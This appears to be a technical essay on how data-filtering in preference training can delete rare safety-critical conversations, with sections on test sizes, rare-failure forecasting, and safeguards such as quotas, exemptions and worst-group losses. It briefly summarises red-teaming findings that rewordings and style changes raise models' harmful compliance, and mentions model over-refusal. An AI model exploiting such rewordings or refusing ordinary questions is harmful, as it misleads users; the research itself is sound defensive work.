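Real paraphrases can differ even more. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reworded each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways and estimated how likely several models were to answer each version harmfully. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million, but for the worst rewording it was 19%. This is an extreme case, and estimates of such tiny probabilities are rough, but many rewordings changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. Rewordings of the same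 request probably have similar embeddings, so a filter could easily keep only the version that the model handles well.

A raw count of failures can also be misleading. A developer learns less about a model from sixty reports that one worker wrote from a template than from six by workers who found the problem independently. The developer can merge the reports for review and still store every variant, along with the number of testers who found it.

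### Uneven coverage in safety tests

Published safety tests have had gaps much like those in red-team data. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorted 3,656 prompts from ten earlier datasets into 44 categories. Self-harm had less than a third as many prompts as fraud. Personal data violations and crimes involving animals were also scarce, while hacking, sexual content and stereotypes were common.

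After Xie and colleagues removed duplicate prompts and low-quality ones, many categories had too few prompts left for a balanced test. They wrote new prompts until each category had ten, for a total of 440. Only 26 of the final prompts were identical to earlier ones.

Having the same number of prompts in each category prevents common categories from dominating the average, but it doesn't ensure that a category covers its hardest cases. The collection rules favoured prompts with a clear unsafe intention and excluded most that a model could answer safely without refusing. A disguised overdose question would probably fail both conditions. The scoring also counts any response that doesn't help with the unsafe request as a refusal, so a curt reply to a suicidal user gets the same mark as a caring one.

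The wording of a prompt also affects whether a model complies. Xie and colleagues rewrote all 440 prompts in 20 ways and tested eight models on the rewritten prompts. One change in writing style raised compliance in every model, by 8 to 19 percentage points. A category can therefore look safe because all its test prompts have the same form.

### What a clean test result means

Even a test with the right kinds of prompts may be too small. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance that it passes all $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

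$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A model with no failures in ten trials could still fail a quarter of the time. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure in that category alone. Sharma and colleagues estimated that a large chatbot has 300,000 conversations a day with severely vulnerable users, so even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean 300 bad replies a day.

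*SORRY-Bench* has ten prompts per category. In 41 of its 44 categories, at least one of the 56 models refused all ten, but this is weak evidence that those models rarely fail. If every model had a true failure rate of 20% in a category and the results were independent, about six of the 56 would refuse all ten by chance.

A developer who compares models trained with and without a filter faces the same problem. Suppose filtering raises the failure rate on disguised overdose conversations from 1% to 10%. A test with ten such conversations would still show no failures 35% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller rise, from 1% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would have to test each model on about 770 conversations. A general safety test may include only a handful of these conversations, so it could easily miss differences like those Kumar and colleagues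 found between harm categories after DPO.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand versions of one template don't meet these conditions, because a model that handles one version well is likely to handle most of the others well. Nor do 3,000 answers to the same prompt, although repeated answers can expose failures that a single answer misses. Angell and colleagues took one answer from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 313 harmful requests, and 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they took 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

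That second figure depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. A judge that wrongly flagged just one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes but don't correct the figure for those mistakes.

In the revised alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns of its own tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

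### Forecasting rare failures

A developer can get more information from a small test by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near-failures to predict the worst case in a much larger set of prompts. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability $p$ that each test prompt produces the harmful behaviour. This takes either many sampled answers or the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful answer.
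2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

If $\psi(n)$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the line is

$$\ln \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi(n) + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The formula comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. It implies that each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor.

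For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Between these two thresholds, $-\ln p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in rarity, it will be 5.18 for one prompt in 10,000 and 3.89 for one in 100,000, which are failure probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. The developer would then expect 100,000 prompts to include one far riskier than any in the test.

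Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across test sizes from 100 to 1,000 prompts, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

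Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues' most important assumption is that test prompts and prompts in real use come from the same distribution. They didn't study what happens when the distributions differ. They also assume that the test is large enough to show how the highest risks grow, and they checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the test's size.

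The assumption about test size can easily fail for a rare emergency. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, a random test of 1,000 messages will include none of them about 61% of the time. The line would then describe the ten riskiest prompts on other subjects. A forecast for disguised overdose questions needs many such questions, and a developer is unlikely to have them if a filter has removed most of them.

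Angell and colleagues reduce the cost of the first step. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the change:

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{model}}(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{copy}}(y_i \mid x)} \, H(y_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of sampled answers, and $H(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge labels answer $y_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise. If 50 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to give each of them, the estimate is $50 \times 0.001 / 500$, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original would usually turn up no harmful ones.

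This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling to produce matching estimates. It requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single messages and on models that don't reason before answering. It would therefore need further work before a developer could apply it to an overdose case in which the warning comes ten messages earlier.

### Blind spots shared by training and test data

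A test can miss a gap in the training data when the same process selected the data for both. If a filter drops disguised overdose questions from the training data, it is likely to drop them again when the developer uses it to build a varied test set. The model can then pass the test without having been trained or tested on those questions.

In the earlier example of equal sampling from clusters, ten draws missed every disguised conversation 82% of the time. If training missed them, a test set built the same way from fresh conversations would have only an 18% chance of including any.

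Keeping training and test data separate can make rare failures harder to detect. Developers often remove test prompts that closely resemble training prompts, so that a model can't pass by memorizing answers. If they measure resemblance with the same embeddings as the diversity filter, they may remove a disguised overdose question from the test because it resembles a headache question in the training data.

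Samvelyan and colleagues provide some direct evidence that a test can overstate a model's safety when its prompts come from the same source as the training prompts. They trained a Llama 2 model to refuse 1,200 prompts from their search and tested it on 300 others they had held back. Attack success on the held-back prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the search again on the retrained model, it found prompts that succeeded 39% of the time. A developer who relied on the held-back prompts would have concluded that the problem was almost gone. However, the new search was a harder test because it adapted to the retrained model, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a filter.

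The forecasts that Angell and colleagues made for unseen prompts have a related weakness. They randomly divided 7,725 rewordings into a test set and a larger set that represented real use. Because each request had 25 rewordings, nearly every request in the larger set also had a version in the test set. Their accurate forecasts therefore show that the method can handle new wordings, but leave open whether it can handle a new kind of danger.

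Conversations from real use can reveal cases that a training filter removed. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from production and from human red teaming. It reported that Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the danger comes from context. Anthropic has tested ambiguous requests, longer conversations and child safety separately from simple harmful requests. For Claude Sonnet 5, it also updated its longer tests on tracking and surveillance to reflect changing threats. Newer models don't always do better on such tests. Anthropic reported mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5.

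Production logs help only if someone can find the dangerous conversations in them. A developer who searches the logs with the same embeddings that hid the disguised overdose questions will probably miss them again. Reviewers could find some by reading a random sample of medication conversations from start to finish, but at the rates in the equal-sampling example, they would have to read about 50 to find one.

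## Safeguards and their costs

A developer who has found dangerous conversations, through red teaming or in production logs, still has to keep the filter from deleting them. Developers and researchers have tried using separate judges for safety prompts and training losses that emphasize badly served groups on preference data. The arguments for quotas, exemptions and deduplication within harm categories are based on arithmetic or on experiments with other kinds of data.

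### Deduplication within harm categories

To stop a filter from deleting a dangerous prompt as a copy of a harmless one, a developer can restrict which pairs it compares:

1. Label every pair with a harm category, or as ordinary.
2. Deduplicate the pairs under each label separately.
3. Combine the survivors.

The filter can then delete an overdose conversation only if another conversation in the same category resembles it. The headache question also stays, so the model can still learn which detail should change its reply.

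Deduplicating within categories prevents absorption but not collapse. In the earlier example, 200 of 100,000 pairs were critical and the filter kept half of the dataset. When most of the critical pairs were near-copies of one another, 37.5 survived on average. Deduplicating within categories would raise that average to 60, but it would still reduce 150 near-copies to ten pairs. It also depends entirely on the labels. If a classifier labels the disguised overdose question as ordinary, the filter can still delete it.

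### Minimum quotas

A quota sets the minimum number of pairs that must remain in each category after filtering. The developer counts the remaining pairs and restores deleted ones in any category that falls short. DRoP bases its image quotas on each class's error rate, which requires training a preliminary model, but a developer can set a simple minimum without one.

Suppose the minimum is 100 critical pairs and the filter has left 37.5. If the developer restores 62.5 deleted critical pairs at random, about 54 will be near-copies of surviving critical pairs, and only about nine will be pairs that the filter deleted in favour of a harmless one. It is better to deduplicate within categories before applying the quota, because this saves all 22.5 critical pairs that would otherwise be deleted in favour of a harmless one.

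How large a quota should be is unclear. According to *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), a 2023 study found that mixing as few as 3% safety examples into ordinary fine-tuning data substantially reduced harmful outputs. In a filtered dataset of 50,000 pairs, 3% would be 1,500 pairs, so the 200 critical pairs could fill only a small part of that quota. The developer would have to find other safety pairs or commission new ones.

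A quota also has to be large enough to include the less obvious cases. If 10% of crisis pairs are disguised, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one. That calculation doesn't apply if the developer fills the quota with the highest-scoring pairs, because those may all be polished, explicit conversations.

### Exempting a reviewed set

The most direct safeguard is to have people review a set of critical pairs, correct the labels, and add the set to the data after all filters have run. If the developer exempts all 200 critical pairs from filtering and keeps 50,000 pairs in total, the critical pairs make up 0.40% of the data, double the original 0.20%. The table compares this safeguard with the others.

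| Safeguard | Most critical pairs are near-copies | Most critical pairs are isolated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 pairs, 0.075% | about 159 pairs, 0.32% |
| Deduplication within categories | 60 pairs, 0.12% | about 181 pairs, 0.36% |
| Minimum of 100 pairs | 100 pairs, 0.20% | about 159 pairs, 0.32% |
| Exemption for all critical pairs | 200 pairs, 0.40% | 200 pairs, 0.40% |

Exempting safety-critical cases from the filter displaces little other data, about 160 ordinary pairs out of 50,000 even in the dataset with many near-copies. But it also keeps every near-copy, so an emergency with 15 versions counts 15 times as much as one with a single version. Reviewers should therefore remove true repeats themselves. The filter should also ignore the exempted cases when it processes the rest of the data. Otherwise it may delete headache questions because they resemble an exempted overdose conversation.

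In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) treated a safety dataset almost as an exception when preparing fine-tuning data for a family of Japanese language models. For most sources, they had another model write the reasoning and the final answer. For AnswerCarefully, a safety dataset with 1,462 prompts, they kept the original answers and generated only the reasoning. They then kept only examples that a judge gave the top score on five measures, including accuracy and detail. The counts for AnswerCarefully after filtering add up to 1,462, so the filter evidently removed none of its prompts.

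Liu and colleagues also repeated this dataset 16 times, but it still made up only about 0.2% of the fine-tuning data. This shows that the procedure is practical, but not that it made the models safer, because the paper doesn't include a comparison with models trained without it.

### FairDeDup's rule with harm categories

If FairDeDup's rule used harm categories instead of demographic concepts, it would keep the conversation closest to the prototype of the least represented category in each duplicate group. Slyman and colleagues note that prototypes don't have to come from written descriptions. A developer could average the embeddings of reviewed crisis conversations, including disguised ones that might not resemble a short description such as "a suicidal user".

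The rule could fail if copied without changes. For example, the conversations kept so far in a medication cluster might have an average similarity of 0.50 to the overdose prototype and 0.10 to the weapons prototype. Weapons would then be the least represented category, so the filter would select the conversation most similar to the weapons prototype. If an overdose conversation scored 0.10 on weapons and a headache question scored 0.12, the filter would keep the headache question.

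Demographic concepts are less prone to this problem because a photograph of a doctor can show a person of any age or gender, while a medication question almost never concerns weapons. The developer could fix the problem by using only the categories that occur in each cluster. The list of categories should also include ordinary requests, or the filter may consistently replace harmless questions with dangerous ones. Even if the revised rule always chose the critical pair, it would keep no more critical pairs than deduplication within categories, and it would discard the harmless neighbour.

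### Separate judges and thresholds

A quality filter designed for ordinary requests can still remove safety-critical pairs that deduplication kept. Liu and colleagues used a separate judge prompt for safety when they built preference data for LLM-jp-4. For each user prompt, they sampled four answers from the model, had a judge model score them, and used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

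| | General prompts | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge scores | Helpfulness, 1 to 10 | Safety, 1 to 5 |
| Minimum score for the chosen answer | 7 | 4 |
| Minimum gap between the answers | 2 | 1 |

The safety thresholds are no more lenient than the helpfulness thresholds, although they look it, because a gap of 1 is 25% of the range on the safety scale, while a gap of 2 is 22% of the range on the helpfulness scale. The difference is in the question the judge is asked. A helpfulness judge might prefer a clear statement of the maximum dose, while a safety judge is more likely to prefer a reply that acknowledges the user's distress.

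Safety prompts produced 1,193 of the smaller model's 154,561 pairs (0.8%) and 1,327 of the larger model's 144,131 (0.9%). Again, there was no comparison with a single judge for all the data. Each prompt's dataset determined its judge, so a disguised overdose question in a general dataset would have gone to the helpfulness judge.

Two of the other rules could remove critical pairs. Liu and colleagues dropped a pair if one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, which would exclude a 150-token crisis reply paired with a 40-token dosage reply. They also required at least one of the four answers to be good. If a model detects a disguised danger in only 10% of its answers, the chance that it does so in at least one of four is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%. This rule is most likely to discard the prompts that the model handles worst.

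Some training methods also keep safety separate from general preference. *BSO* (2026) describes data in which each answer is labeled safe or unsafe as well as preferred or rejected. Safe RLHF uses a cost model for harm alongside the reward model, and trains the language model to be helpful while keeping harm below a limit. Another approach adds a safety margin to DPO, but only for pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, so the margin doesn't help a model choose a caring reply over a curt but safe one.

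*Pharmacist* (2025) uses a selection method designed for safety data, which made training 2.46 times as fast as training on all the safety examples. Such a method could still drop the examples of a rare danger, because it also keeps only a subset of the data.

### Repairing weak answers

If a dangerous prompt fails a filter because its chosen answer is poor, the developer can fix the answer instead of deleting the pair, as Llama 3's developers did with difficult coding prompts. The old answer can then serve as the rejected one.

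In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested an automated version on sensitive prompts. A model rewrote the prompt to bring out a legitimate need, then rewrote its own answer to meet that need safely. They trained the model on the rewritten answers that a judge found more helpful than the originals.

On one set of 939 prompts, the judge preferred the rewritten answers overall for six of the seven models, even before the additional training. For the strongest model, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen, it preferred the rewritten answer 70.1% of the time and the original 3.7%. The weakest model, Mistral 7B, made its answers worse. In almost every comparison, the judge found the two answers equally harmless. The training used single answers, so *SHARD* supports repair in general but doesn't test it on preference pairs.

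*SHARD* is a poor match for the disguised overdose question because it tells the model to assume that users mean well. For self-harm, its guidelines allow intervention only to make sure that a decision is informed and voluntary, not to override it. A developer who wants the model to recognise an overdose would need different guidelines or human specialists. At 20 minutes per pair, a specialist would need about 67 hours to repair 200 pairs.

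### Weighting duplicate groups

A developer can also delete near-copies but give the survivor extra weight. If an example comes from a duplicate group of size $m$, its weight is $m^a$, where $a$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\ell_i$ as the DPO loss on surviving pair $i$, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_i m_i^a \, \ell_i}{\sum_i m_i^a}$$

At $a = 0$, every survivor has a weight of 1, as in ordinary deduplication. At $a = 1$, the survivor of a group of 15 has a weight of 15, as if the developer had replaced all 15 pairs with copies of it. At $a = 0.5$, that survivor has a weight of about 3.9.

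If the filter chooses survivors at random, an example survives with probability $1/m$ and then has weight $m^a$, so its expected weight is $m^{a-1}$. When $a = 1$, the expected weight is 1 for every example, so each category's expected share returns to its original value. The critical pairs in the example therefore return to 0.20% in both datasets, up from 0.075% where most of them are near-copies and down from 0.32% where most are isolated.

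Weighting can't restore a critical pair that the filter deleted while keeping a harmless one. Suppose a disguised overdose conversation shares a group with three headache questions, and only one of the headache questions survives. At $a = 1$, the surviving question has a weight of 4, so the deleted overdose conversation adds weight to a pair that teaches the model to give the dose. A larger $a$ makes this worse. If the overdose conversation survives instead, it gets the weight of the three headache questions, which could encourage over-refusal.

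Keeping every pair and giving each a weight of $m^{a-1}$ avoids this. The group's total weight is still $m^a$, but the model trains on all its members. In the group of four, the overdose conversation has a weight of 0.25 at $a = 0$, instead of a 25% chance of being kept. *SoftDedup* (2024) does something similar for pretraining. It estimates how common each text is from its four-word sequences, and gives common texts less weight instead of deleting them. But training may take longer, because the model still has to process the near-copies.

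Most of the evidence on duplicate-group weights comes from pretraining. Tang and colleagues repeated a document three times if it had two to five copies and ten times if it had more than 1,000, according to *FineWeb2*, which sets its own weights by quality. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese web text, gives larger groups more weight but caps the weight of very large ones, which are often spam. Its software can also label duplicates without deleting any, so a developer can change the rule later.

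Importance weights may have less effect than their size suggests. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that weights affect a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades over repeated passes if the network can fit all the data. *Importance Tempering* (2022) describes similar findings and proposes an alternative that raises worst-group accuracy.

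Under the DPO loss, once a pair's margin is large, its influence is roughly $e^{-\text{margin}}$. A weight of 15 multiplies that influence by 15, which has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln 15$, or about 2.7. The extra weight therefore stops mattering once training increases the margin by another 2.7. Developers often train with DPO for only a few passes over the data (two for LLM-jp-4), so the weights may still have an effect when training ends.

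### Losses that emphasize the worst group

Group sizes don't show which dangers a model handles badly. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use the training loss to find out. Instead of the average loss, their method minimizes the loss on whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\pi \max_g \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

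Here $\pi$ is the model and $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the data for group $g$. Training approaches this goal gradually, with a weight $\alpha_g$ for each group:

1. Draw a pair at random from the whole dataset and calculate its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply its group's weight by $\exp(\eta N \ell / N_g)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, $N$ is the number of pairs and $N_g$ is the number in the group.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
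4. Update the model on the pair, with the update multiplied by $N \alpha_g / N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for training drawing fewer pairs from small groups. If the loss is 0.7 on crisis pairs and 0.1 on ordinary ones, the ratio of the crisis weight to the ordinary weight grows on average by a factor of $e^{0.6\eta}$ per step. Starting from equal weights, the crisis group would have about 95% of the total weight after $5/\eta$ steps if neither loss changed. In practice, the crisis loss should fall as its weight rises.

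Ramesh and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to match survey answers from five countries, using a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Their method improved loss and accuracy for the worst-served country. In simulations, it also did better than weighting groups by size alone, particularly when some groups were harder to learn than others. This is direct evidence from preference data, but each country had between 309 and 712 questions, so none was nearly as rare as crisis cases.

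The method is riskier for very small groups. With 200 critical pairs among 100,000, $N/N_g$ is 500, so one mislabelled critical pair can cause a very large update. A group may also have a high loss because people disagree about which responses are better, as with poetry. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst group can reduce average performance. They offer a setting that balances worst-group and average performance, but leave open how to choose it.

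*STaR-DRO* (2026) limits how much weight any group can receive. Its experiments cover extracting structured information from text, and it only proposes an extension to preference data.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that giving some groups more weight can shift errors onto smaller groups in which the outcome being predicted is more common. It also notes that reweighting may correct harm when labels undercount a group's true cases, as they probably do for disguised crises. Developers therefore need to check the error rate for every group, not only the group they meant to help.

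The closest match to the problem of rare harm categories is Cat-DPO. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-DPO*, give each category its own safety margin, which tightens while the model still gives unsafe responses in that category and relaxes as it improves. In general, a developer can add a margin to DPO by subtracting a number $\delta_c$ for category $c$ inside the loss:

$$-\log \sigma(\text{margin} - \delta_c)$$

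With $\delta_c = 2$, a pair whose ordinary margin is 4 has an influence of about 0.12 instead of 0.02, so the model learns from it for longer.

Yang and colleagues tested Cat-DPO on two language models against six other preference-training methods. Cat-DPO improved average helpfulness and harmlessness and narrowed the gap between the best and worst harm categories. This is good evidence that training can correct some uneven performance, but they didn't test the method on data that had been through a diversity filter. If a filter removed every pair in a category, Cat-DPO would have no data to train on for that category.

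*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) reports results for high-severity prompts separately. Its risk-averse methods for preference learning emphasize the worst outcomes instead of the average. To measure robustness, the paper divides the average of the worst quarter of results by the average of all results, so a score of 1 means the worst quarter was no worse than the rest. Across 17 harm categories of these prompts, ordinary fine-tuning scored between 0.10 and 0.32, while the risk-averse methods scored at least 0.64 in most categories. The risk-averse methods also consistently outperformed comparable risk-neutral methods. Some categories had few prompts, and the experiment didn't vary how the training data were filtered.

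### Auditing a filter

A developer can test a filter before training anything. An audit could work as follows:

1. Have specialists write several hundred critical pairs and label each by category, by severity, and as explicit or disguised.
2. Plant them among the real data in small batches, so that they don't count as copies of one another.
3. Run the complete filter and repeat it with different random seeds.
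4. Report the retention rate for each label, which step deleted each lost pair, and whether a harmless pair survived in its place.
5. Have people read a sample of the real pairs that the filter deleted.

If 60 of 100 independent planted pairs survive, the 95% margin of error on the retention rate is about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a filter that keeps most explicit cases but few disguised ones. The result applies to real data only if the planted pairs resemble real conversations, so specialists should base the pairs on actual cases where privacy allows. The developer should remove the planted pairs before the final run.

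Reading deleted pairs at random can easily miss the critical ones. In the dataset with many near-copies, about 162 of the 50,000 deleted pairs are critical, so a reviewer who reads 300 at random has a 38% chance of seeing none of them. Reviewers would be more efficient if they started with deleted pairs whose chosen answer differs greatly from that of the pair the filter kept instead. An overdose conversation deleted in favour of a headache question should rank high by this measure.

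*FineWeb2* is a partial precedent because it reports removal rates for duplicate groups of different sizes, and its developers also released the data from before filtering. For less common languages, they added a filter that looked for words characteristic of the language, but kept a rejected document if its web address indicated the right language. A similar second check on preference data could, for example, restore a deleted conversation if an earlier message mentions suicide. The *FineWeb2* audit covered language and text quality, not harm.

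### Over-refusal and overfitting

Protecting dangerous cases from the filter can make a model too cautious, as experiments with small safety datasets have shown. If a developer exempts crisis conversations but the filter removes half of the headache questions, the model may treat ordinary questions about painkillers as emergencies.

One remedy is to exempt similar harmless conversations too. In the example, the developer could also exempt the headache question most similar to each exempted overdose conversation, which would add only 200 pairs. Safer training doesn't always cause over-refusal, as Kumar and colleagues used staged training that reduced harmful answers without making the models refuse too much. But a developer would still need to test harmless medication questions separately, since a general over-refusal test may include very few.

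Repeating or heavily weighting a few examples also risks overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe severe overfitting in safety training with DPO in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*. They attribute it to models understanding one answer in a pair better than the other, and adjust how strongly the model learns from each. This improved safety while keeping general abilities competitive.

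That result doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, which helped in the fine-tuning experiments on reasoning. A sensible precaution is to cap the weights and focus on creating new variants of an emergency. The developer can detect overfitting by keeping whole duplicate groups out of training and testing on them.

### Labelling costs and errors

Almost all these safeguards need labels for dangerous cases. Labelling 100,000 pairs by hand would take nearly 1,700 hours at one minute each. A classifier can reduce the work. The one in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) separates safe from unsafe examples with 95.6% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of both. Sorting prompts by type of harm may be harder. Manoranjan and colleagues report 89.6% accuracy for a small classifier with five categories.

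In real preference data, most pairs flagged as critical would be false alarms, as happens when classifiers flag suicidal messages in real use. A classifier that was right 95.6% of the time on both kinds of pair would flag about 191 of the 200 critical pairs, but also about 4,400 of the 99,800 ordinary ones. *FineWeb2* shows the same problem with languages, since more than 90% of the documents in some collections for rare languages were in a related, more common language.

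False alarms are tolerable if people review the flagged pairs. Checking 4,600 pairs for a minute each takes about 77 hours, and reviewers can correct the preference labels at the same time. The nine missed pairs matter more, because they probably include the best-disguised cases. A lower threshold for flagging would catch more of them but give reviewers more pairs to check.

### Dangers that no list contains

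Category labels can't protect examples of a danger that nobody has thought of. Risk-averse training may help, since it can emphasize bad outcomes that nobody has labeled, but only if the filter has left some examples. A developer can make that more likely by setting aside a random 5% of the original dataset before filtering and adding it back afterwards. If an unknown danger appears in 20 pairs, this reserve has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, whatever the filter removes.

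In the dataset of 100,000 pairs, the reserve would make up 5,000 (10%) of the 50,000 pairs that remain. It would bring back some duplicates and bad labels, and one example may be too few to change a model's behaviour. Storing the deleted pairs with their duplicate-group labels has smaller drawbacks and doesn't affect training. When someone discovers a new danger, the developer can search the deleted pairs for relevant examples and restore them before training the next model.
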